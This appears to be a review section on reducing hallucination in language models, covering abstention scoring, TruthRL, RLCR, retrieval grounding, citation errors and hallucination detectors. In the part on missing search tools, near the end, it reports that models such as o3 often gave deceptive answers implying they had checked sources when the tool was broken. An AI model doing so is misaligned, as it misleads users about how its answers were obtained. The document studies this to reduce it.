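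With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. The table shows how the same model would fare under other penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Expected score at 60% confidence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
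| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

The preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula yields 3. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, so it rewards answering whenever a model is more likely to be right than wrong.

Many hallucination benchmarks already penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do so too, and to state the confidence threshold for answering in their instructions. A single model can then adjust when it abstains and score best at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, a model that answers more often may score best under a small penalty, and one that abstains more often may score best under a large penalty.

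### Objections to the incentive argument

The proof shows that guessing maximises a benchmark score, but not that developers' training follows benchmark scores closely enough to cause hallucination. Developers can train for caution despite the leaderboards, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 35% abstention rate on SimpleQA suggests. They may also favour confident answers for other reasons, for instance if human raters prefer them.

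There is better evidence that an accuracy-only reward in training has this effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training, which typically rewards only correct final answers, reduced abstention on AbstentionBench by an average of 24%. The loss extended to mathematics and science, the subjects in which these models get the most practice. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's data on GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Public leaderboards plausibly influence training rewards, but that is harder to test.

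Another objection is that a penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't help it identify which questions to decline. Kalai and colleagues reply that models' answers and activations carry signals about whether the answers are correct, which the probe studies confirm. But a model won't necessarily act on a usable signal. In a later version of their paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models that were given a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

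Kalai and colleagues argue that supplying missing facts through search does not solve the problem, because accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful, and search does not help a model count letters. They concede that sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, since it ignores how serious an error is and leaves no place for a partial answer or a clarifying question. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but this harm varies so much between uses that they settle for stating an arbitrary threshold openly.

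### TruthRL's three-valued reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of rule to training. Their reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Because a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains, this reward should teach a model to answer when it is more than 50% confident.

They use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model write a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. The advantage of a response with reward *r* is

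*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, both responses earn −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a three-valued reward, the abstention earns 0 and the wrong answer −1, so their advantages are +1 and −1 and the model becomes more likely to abstain. If the group instead contains one abstention and one correct answer, the abstention earns less and becomes less likely. The three-valued reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model keeps getting wrong and discourages it on questions the model can answer, without anyone labelling which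 are which.

Wei, Yang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without retrieved documents, using four question sets: CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives averages over the four sets, as percentages of all questions. Questions answered neither correctly nor wrongly are abstentions. "Two-valued" means the same training with the +1 and −1 reward.

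| Setting | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | Prompt only | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | −38.7 |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | −1.5 |
| | Two-valued | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | −42.0 |
| | TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama, no retrieval | Prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | −20.9 |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | −13.6 |
| | Two-valued | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | −26.7 |
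| | TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen, retrieval | Prompt only | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 | −7.9 |
| | R-Tuning | 37.7 | 35.6 | 26.7 | 2.1 |
| | Two-valued | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 | −2.3 |
| | TruthRL | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama, retrieval | Prompt only | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | −16.4 |
| | R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 | −8.7 |
| | Two-valued | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| | TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |

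The contrast between the two rewards is the most direct evidence here for Kalai and colleagues' argument. The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers in every setting and almost eliminated abstention. Compared with that reward, giving abstention a value of zero reduced wrong answers by 29 to 58 percentage points and correct answers by 6 to 10 points. In all four settings, the trade is worthwhile for anyone who minds a wrong answer even a third as much as they value a right one.

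TruthRL also did better than R-Tuning, though the margin varied by setting. For Qwen without retrieval, R-Tuning gave slightly fewer wrong answers than TruthRL, but only about half as many correct ones. Its net score was a little higher than TruthRL's on Natural Questions and MuSiQue, because both methods were close to zero there and R-Tuning abstained more. For Llama without retrieval, R-Tuning did not abstain selectively. It was right on 37% of the questions it attempted, compared with 38% for the prompted model and 60% for TruthRL.

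With retrieval, the gap was wider. Qwen gave about the same share of correct answers with TruthRL and R-Tuning, but more than twice as many wrong ones with R-Tuning. This is probably because Wei, Yang and colleagues built the R-Tuning baseline by sampling 256 responses to each training question and relabelling the question "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. Retrieved documents make it easy to hit the right answer at least once, so few questions would get the new label. The original R-Tuning and the version by Cheng, Sun and colleagues both used stricter standards, which would probably have made this baseline more cautious. The comparison therefore favours TruthRL over one lenient version of refusal-aware fine-tuning.

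TruthRL's most widely quoted result is a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, for Llama on CRAG with retrieval. Correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% in the same setting. Without retrieval, correct answers fell slightly on average in both models, so nearly all of the improvement came from declining questions the model would have got wrong. On MuSiQue's multi-step questions, TruthRL's net score stayed below zero in all four settings, which is slightly worse than declining every question.

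Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. If every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero, so the group provides no training signal to start answering again. Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues in which this kind of training could collapse into constant abstention. TruthRL's models were far from always abstaining, but a larger penalty for wrong answers would increase the risk.

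### RLCR and honest confidence

TruthRL builds one threshold into the model. A developer who wants to choose the threshold later needs a model that reports how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer followed by a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions such as a 70% chance of rain.

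To see why this rewards honesty, suppose the answer is correct with probability *p*. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². The average, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*, simplifies to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability and lowers the expected reward otherwise. At *p* = 0.6, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while a stated confidence of 1 earns 0.20. When the stated confidence equals *p*, the expected reward is *p*², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. A model therefore gains nothing by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

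Other scoring rules can lack this protection. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of supporting text. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the evidence was often incomplete. They compared RLCR with the same training under a correctness-only reward, separate classifiers that judge the correctness-only model's answers, and a linear probe on that model's final layer.

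The main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. AUC measures how well stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The other six datasets in the table contain questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, and were not used in this training.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error | AUC |
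|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness + probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness + best classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model's calibration errors, 0.37 and 0.46, equal the shares of its answers that were wrong, as one would expect from a model whose stated confidence is always near 100%. RLCR largely corrected this overconfidence on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, RLCR's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

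RLCR beat the probe on both measures in a rare direct comparison between a training reward and an interpretability method. But the probe was weak. It used only the final layer of a model that had learned to sound certain, whereas other probe studies usually search for the most informative layer.

RLCR doesn't by itself reduce hallucination as this comparison measures it. The RLCR model answered every HotpotQA question and got 37.9% wrong, compared with 37.0% for the correctness-only model. RLCR helps only when a system withholds answers below a confidence threshold, and then the AUC matters more than the calibration error. A model that is right 62% of the time could report 62% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

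Something similar happened when Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, to state calibrated confidence. Two of the three trained versions gave their confidence as 29% on about 99% of answers. Moon fine-tuned on fixed targets and did not use RLCR, which has an AUC of 0.69, well above chance. Still, the result shows why a low calibration error should be reported with a second measure.

In a separate experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model on 15,000 mathematics problems and reduced its calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. They first fine-tuned the best-calibrated version on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis. Its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because this fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

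### Checking answers against documents

TruthRL and RLCR both need questions with a known answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) describes a "binary retrieval-augmented reward" that also works for long, open-ended responses. The training system retrieves documents relevant to a response and checks the response against them. It gives a reward of one if the whole response is factually correct and zero otherwise. After training, the model answers without the documents.

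A model can raise a continuous reward, such as the share of claims that the documents support, by padding its answer with safe claims, but under the binary reward padding only adds chances to make a mistake. However, the binary reward penalizes one error in sixty claims as much as thirty errors, which gives the model a strong reason to say less. An abstention makes no claim that a document could contradict, so the binary reward also needs something to keep answers informative, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model's text.

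Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 reasoning models and compared it with supervised training and a continuous reward. It reduced hallucination in open-ended answers by 39.3%, more than either alternative. On short questions, the models learned to output "I don't know", and wrong answers fell by 44.4% on PopQA and 21.7% on GPQA. Performance on instruction following, mathematics and code did not decline, whereas the continuous reward lowered the quality of responses.

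The 39.3% reduction comes from changing the model alone, so it is most comparable to the 10% reduction that *Features as Rewards* reports without probes running, not the 58% headline figure. The two studies used different models and counted errors differently, so the gap is only suggestive. For short questions, withholding answers at random could reduce wrong answers by the same percentage, so the figures are weak evidence that the models selectively withheld wrong answers.

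### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Based on Kalai and colleagues' proposal, one option that takes less compute than training is to tell the model the scoring rule and let it choose whether to answer. Zong and colleagues used this idea in a prompt called I-CALM, which states a payoff for each outcome. The prompt also includes a request for the model's confidence and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The standard payoffs are +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining.

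On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions with this prompt, almost twice as many as with a prompt that only told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its correct ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered almost no questions with the simpler prompt and 45% with this one, where 51.5% of its answers were wrong.

A confidence threshold applied outside the model did about as well as I-CALM in some cases. Zong and colleagues ranked each model's answers by its stated confidence and kept enough of the top ones to match I-CALM's coverage. For GPT-5 mini, 32.3% of the answers kept this way were wrong, compared with 35.5% for I-CALM. I-CALM was slightly better for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and clearly better for Llama, where 57.1% of the answers kept by confidence ranking were wrong.

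The prompt works, but apparently not because the models calculate expected payoffs. If a correct answer earns *α*, a wrong one loses *β* and an abstention earns *γ*, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only when confidence exceeds (*β* + *γ*)/(*α* + *β*). The table compares this threshold with what GPT-5 mini did when Zong and colleagues made one payoff extreme.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Rational threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers kept |
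|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times as large had almost no effect, although it should have led the model to answer only when almost certain. A reward of 40 for abstaining did make the model more cautious, but it still gave two thirds of the answers it had right, each of which earned 39 points less than abstaining would have. Removing the five principles from the standard prompt raised coverage from 56% to 68%, although the principles don't mention rewards or penalties. The model seems to respond more to the general suggestion that caution is welcome than to the size of the rewards and penalties.

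Moon separated these two influences more directly. He tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The test covered 12 versions of these models from successive stages of post-training. The prompt used the rule from Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* paper, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*. This sets the same threshold as the penalty version. Half of the tests added an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

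| | No rule | *t* = 50% | *t* = 75% | *t* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a 75% threshold, it raised average abstention from 20% to 91%, whereas raising the threshold from 50% to 90% left abstention flat or slightly reduced it. Without the line, some models also declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of confidence. This happened on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the model.

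The flat second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because abstention above 90% has little room to rise. However, abstention rates also changed by at most 3.4 points in four other open models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line. Small models may be bad at following the stated rule, since the frontier models in the *Nature* paper did respond in the right direction. Moon's results still show that a high abstention rate doesn't prove a model is following the rule.

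With the added line, the final version of OLMo 3 declined at least 483 of the 500 questions, but it would have answered about 32% of those correctly if it had been forced to answer.

Moon then used a program, instead of the models, to decide when to abstain. He had each model answer every question, asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was true, and used labelled examples to convert the reply into a probability that the answer was correct. The program showed only the answers whose probability exceeded *t*. Coverage now fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" line only at 50%. At 75% the difference was too small to show which was better, and at 90% neither method did noticeably better than declining every question.

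This external threshold depends on labelled examples that resemble the questions people will ask. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA's more obscure questions, the model answered 29% of them at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

Training a model to follow the stated threshold was harder. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. How often it answered also depended on the prompt's wording. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence made it answer questions it had been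 declining.

It may work better to fix the penalty before training, as TruthRL does, and train a separate model for each level of risk. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Models trained for one penalty each did better, and at high penalties they beat an external threshold.

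## Retrieval and search grounding

Rewards can teach a model when to answer, but they give it few new facts. Retrieval grounding supplies facts by adding documents to the prompt when a user asks a question, whereas the reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses documents only during training. Each step between the question and the answer can remove or add errors.

### From question to cited answer

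One question in the FACTS suite, a set of factuality tests from Google, asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted orphan designation to the drug with DrugBank ID DB11978. According to Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the answer is October. To answer from memory, a model must have learned both which drug has that number and when the agency made its decision. With a search tool, it can look up both facts:

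1. The model forms a query. Searching first for the drug and then for its designation means it doesn't have to remember the link between them. If it guesses the drug's name instead, all the later steps may concern the wrong drug.
2. The search engine retrieves pages. These can contain rare or recent facts that the model never learned, but they can also be unreliable, out of date or about a similar decision by another agency.
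3. The system places passages from those pages in the prompt. The model can now read the date instead of recalling it, unless the system has cut the relevant sentence to save space.
4. The model answers. A clear statement in a passage can override a false memory. The model can also misread the passage, combine two facts wrongly or ignore the text in favour of what it remembers.
5. The model cites a source. A reader can then check the answer, but a citation to a page that doesn't support the answer makes an error more convincing.

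Abstention training cannot produce the October date if the model never learned it. At best, the model still gives every correct answer it could already give and declines the rest. Retrieval can increase the number of questions it answers correctly. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, using 500 questions from each of two sets that require combining facts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures using the AA-Omniscience formulas.

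| Questions | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | No | 6.6% | 63.6% | 29.8% | 68% | −57 |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% | 83% | −31 |
| HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 60.4% | 7.6% | 89% | −28 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 44.2% | 9.2% | 83% | 2 |

On HotpotQA, documents mostly replaced wrong answers with correct ones. On MuSiQue, they more than quadrupled the number of correct answers, but wrong answers barely fell and abstentions dropped by 18 points, so the hallucination rate rose. If Mistral had abstained whenever it would have answered wrongly, its net score on MuSiQue would have been 6.6 without documents and 28.8 with them. Its actual score with documents was −31.

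### The same model with and without search

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a larger comparison on long answers. The prompts came from the two parts of LongFact, which ask about concepts and about specific objects such as people or places, and from FActScore, which asks for biographies. The o3 model listed the claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten by browsing the web. The table gives the percentage of false claims when the answering model could not browse and when it could, taken from the charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

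| Model | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of gpt-5-thinking's errors and 86% of o4-mini's. Biographies contain many dates and positions that a model may not have memorised but can find by searching. Browsing helped much less with general concepts, where o4-mini's error rate rose slightly, though this may be noise.

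On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it. Search is therefore not the only way to reduce false claims in long answers, but we can't tell from these figures which of the many differences between the two models was responsible.

These rates are shares of claims, so they don't show how much each model wrote or how often it declined to give a detail. The grader and the browsing model both search the web, so both may accept a mistake that many pages repeat. This would make browsing look somewhat more effective than it is.

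Models still make major factual errors when they can browse. In OpenAI's test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's contained at least one such error, according to the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

*HalluHard* (2026), a newer test that uses multi-turn conversations, separates reference failures, which concern the source a model cites, from content-grounding failures, which concern whether that source supports the content. With web search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, a relative reduction of about 77%. Its rate of content-grounding failures fell from 73.8% to 51.6%, a relative reduction of only 30%. Making a model cite a suitable source seems much easier than making it stick to what the source supports.

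The error rates in *HalluHard* are much higher than in OpenAI's tests, partly because its questions are designed to be hard. On tasks that require citations, hallucination became more common as conversations went on.

### Memory and search in the FACTS suite

Google's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, includes a Parametric test, which measures answers from memory, and a Search test, which gives every model the same web search tool. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on Parametric and 55% lower on Search.

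These error rates count abstentions as errors, but the results from Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues allow abstentions to be separated from wrong answers. In the table, wrong answers are all responses other than correct answers and abstentions, so they include a few that the grader could not classify.

| Model | Memory: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Search: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
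| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave 36% fewer wrong answers than its predecessor on the memory test and half as many on the search test. The rest of its 55% improvement on the search test came from abstaining less. Both models used the same search engine, so Gemini 3 Pro must have been better at choosing queries, reading the results or filling gaps from memory. It ran slightly fewer searches per question.

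The difference between a model's memory score and its search score doesn't measure the effect of search, because the two tests use different questions. The memory test includes only questions that five open-weight models all failed to answer. The search test often requires several facts, and it excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues do report a direct comparison for one group of questions in the search test. Before the final filtering, the Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of these correctly without search and 38% with it, a gain that depends on how well the models can use the search tool.

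Still, the table shows that a model's ranking on the memory test poorly predicts its ranking on the search test. Among these five models, Claude 4.5 Opus had the most wrong answers on the memory test and nearly the fewest on the search test. GPT-5 mini abstained on two thirds of the memory questions but answered two thirds of the search questions correctly.

Better search also doesn't guarantee more faithful answers from a supplied document. In the suite's Grounding test, the model must write a long answer based only on a supplied text of up to 32,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, down from 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% on Search but only 36.2% on Grounding.

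### When the passages are incomplete

Access to documents can discourage abstention. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an early search system, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web. On TruthfulQA, the original GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when given a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. WebGPT repeated fewer common misconceptions, but it sometimes quoted unreliable sources.

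Joren and colleagues examined this problem by separating sufficient context from insufficient context. Context is sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a passage can be sufficient and false, and researchers can judge it without knowing the right answer.

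They report that adding documents cut abstentions from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The 52% figure can't describe all the questions in any of their three main test sets, because Claude answered about 51% or more of each set correctly when it had documents, and the two shares would add up to more than 100%. It may describe only the questions with insufficient passages.

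Much of the drop in abstention is desirable. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, Gemini declined every question when given no documents. It answered 89% correctly with sufficient passages and 41% correctly with insufficient ones. The danger is that it treats these last two situations alike.

A smaller set of 115 hand-labelled questions shows more clearly what the models do when the passages are sufficient (63 questions) and when they are insufficient (52 questions).

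| Model | Sufficient: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Insufficient: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

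When the passages were insufficient, the models answered 15% to 40% of the questions wrongly. Claude was the most reliable model when it had enough information but one of the least reliable when it didn't. Each figure on the right rests on only 52 questions, which Joren and colleagues deliberately made difficult by including closely related text. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

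Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may make a model more confident, even if it doesn't contain the answer. This would fit the "can't answer" circuit, in which a familiar name can switch off the default refusal. A passage that mentions the person in the question might do the same, although the researchers didn't examine the models' activations.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

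Making the system abstain whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers, because the larger models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly in the main tests. A model can sometimes answer from its training alone, or by combining a fact in the passage with one learned in training. It can also answer yes-or-no questions correctly by chance.

Joren and colleagues instead combine two signals. A separate model with 24 billion parameters reads the question and the passages and gives a label *s*, which is 1 if any part of the text is sufficient and 0 otherwise. The answering model estimates the probability *q* that its own answer is correct. A simple logistic regression turns these into a predicted probability of a correct answer:

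*p* = σ(*b* + *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*q*)

The weights come from questions with known answers. Like Terven and colleagues' selector, the system shows an answer only if *p* is above an adjustable threshold. An insufficient passage lowers *p*, but the system can still show an answer if the model is very confident in it.

The method raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, it was more than 5% better than confidence alone at about 70% coverage. For Gemma 2 27B, the gain on HotpotQA exceeded 10% when the system answered only the questions it was surest of. Gemma had no gain on MuSiQue, where the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero, probably because Gemma got most questions wrong even with sufficient passages. The benefit is modest for a system that has to run a second large model on every question.

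Fine-tuning worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples. For 400 of the examples whose passages were insufficient, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The training data may explain this. They estimated that about 56% of the HotpotQA examples they drew on had insufficient passages, so in the HotpotQA version of the experiment, nearly two thirds of such examples still trained the model to answer. According to Kang and colleagues' account of blind guessing, this should encourage hallucination. The result is therefore weak evidence against abstention training with retrieval, and TruthRL's models often abstained when they had documents.

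### Citations in deployed tools

Commercial products add a search or document system around the model, and their errors are harder to trace to one step. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three such products with the same queries about one collection of documents. Google's NotebookLM, which retrieves passages and cites them, hallucinated in 2 of 15 responses, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. Gemini's faulty responses contained four hallucinations on average, and ChatGPT's contained 1.5.

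The study attributes NotebookLM's lower rate to its focus on citations. That is plausible, but each product was tested on 15 responses, and chance alone would produce a gap between NotebookLM and ChatGPT at least this large about one time in five. The products also run on different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of citations.

Research agents, which run many searches before writing a report, had a similar problem. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) counts a task as hallucinated if the agent's answer has an invalid citation or isn't supported by the cited page. By this measure, OpenAI's Deep Research, the best system tested, hallucinated in 23% of tasks, and the other systems did in at least half. The true rates are probably higher, since hallucination can also contribute to other kinds of error. People who did the same tasks never invented a web address.

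These figures count a whole task as a failure if a long report contains even one unsupported statement, so they can't be compared with the share of false claims in the GPT-5 tests. They show that users still have to open a cited report's sources before relying on it, and *HalluHard*'s results with GPT-5.2 suggest that this remained true in 2026.

### When the search tool is missing

Search can also fail completely, and the model then has to tell the user that it couldn't look anything up. Earlier OpenAI models often invented an answer instead. To train GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. In a test with broken browsing tools, 11% of gpt-5-thinking's responses were deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's. This reward for abstention depends on both the state of the tools and what the model knows.

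OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI updated the test later in September 2026 and then published failure rates of 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra. The ratio is nearly fifty, but it should not be mixed with the original result. The absolute rates are more informative, because when the lower rate is only a few per cent, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. The improvement also varied within the GPT-6 family. On the updated test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed only about three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

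A model can fail this test even when its answer is correct, by answering from memory and misleading the user into thinking that it had checked. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage this behaviour, so failures should be rarer in practice. An unavailable tool is also an easy case because the model can detect that the search failed, whereas it is much harder to detect that a successful search returned passages without the necessary fact.

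### Detecting neglect of the retrieved text

Even with the right passage in its prompt, a model can write something that the passage doesn't support. *ReDeEP* (2024) tries to detect this from the model's internal computations. It calculates one score for how much the model uses the supplied text and another for how much it relies on knowledge stored in its weights. A regression then combines the two scores to predict whether the output is a hallucination.

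*ReDeEP* measures both how much a model uses the retrieved document and how much it relies on stored knowledge, because either measure alone can be misleading. For instance, a model may rely heavily on stored knowledge and still agree with the document because both give the same date. On two datasets and with several models, *ReDeEP* detected hallucinations more accurately than methods that considered only one of the two. Scoring whole chunks of text generally worked better than scoring individual tokens, probably because a claim is easier to match with its source when its words stay together.

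The same study tested a companion method, AARF, meant to reduce these hallucinations, and used GPT-4o to judge how truthful the answers were. The evidence for detection is stronger because the study compared its detector with many others. A detector of this kind could complement Joren and colleagues' sufficiency label, which is based only on the passages, by checking how the model used them. Neither method can verify that the retrieved page is true.

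## Comparing the methods on the same benchmarks

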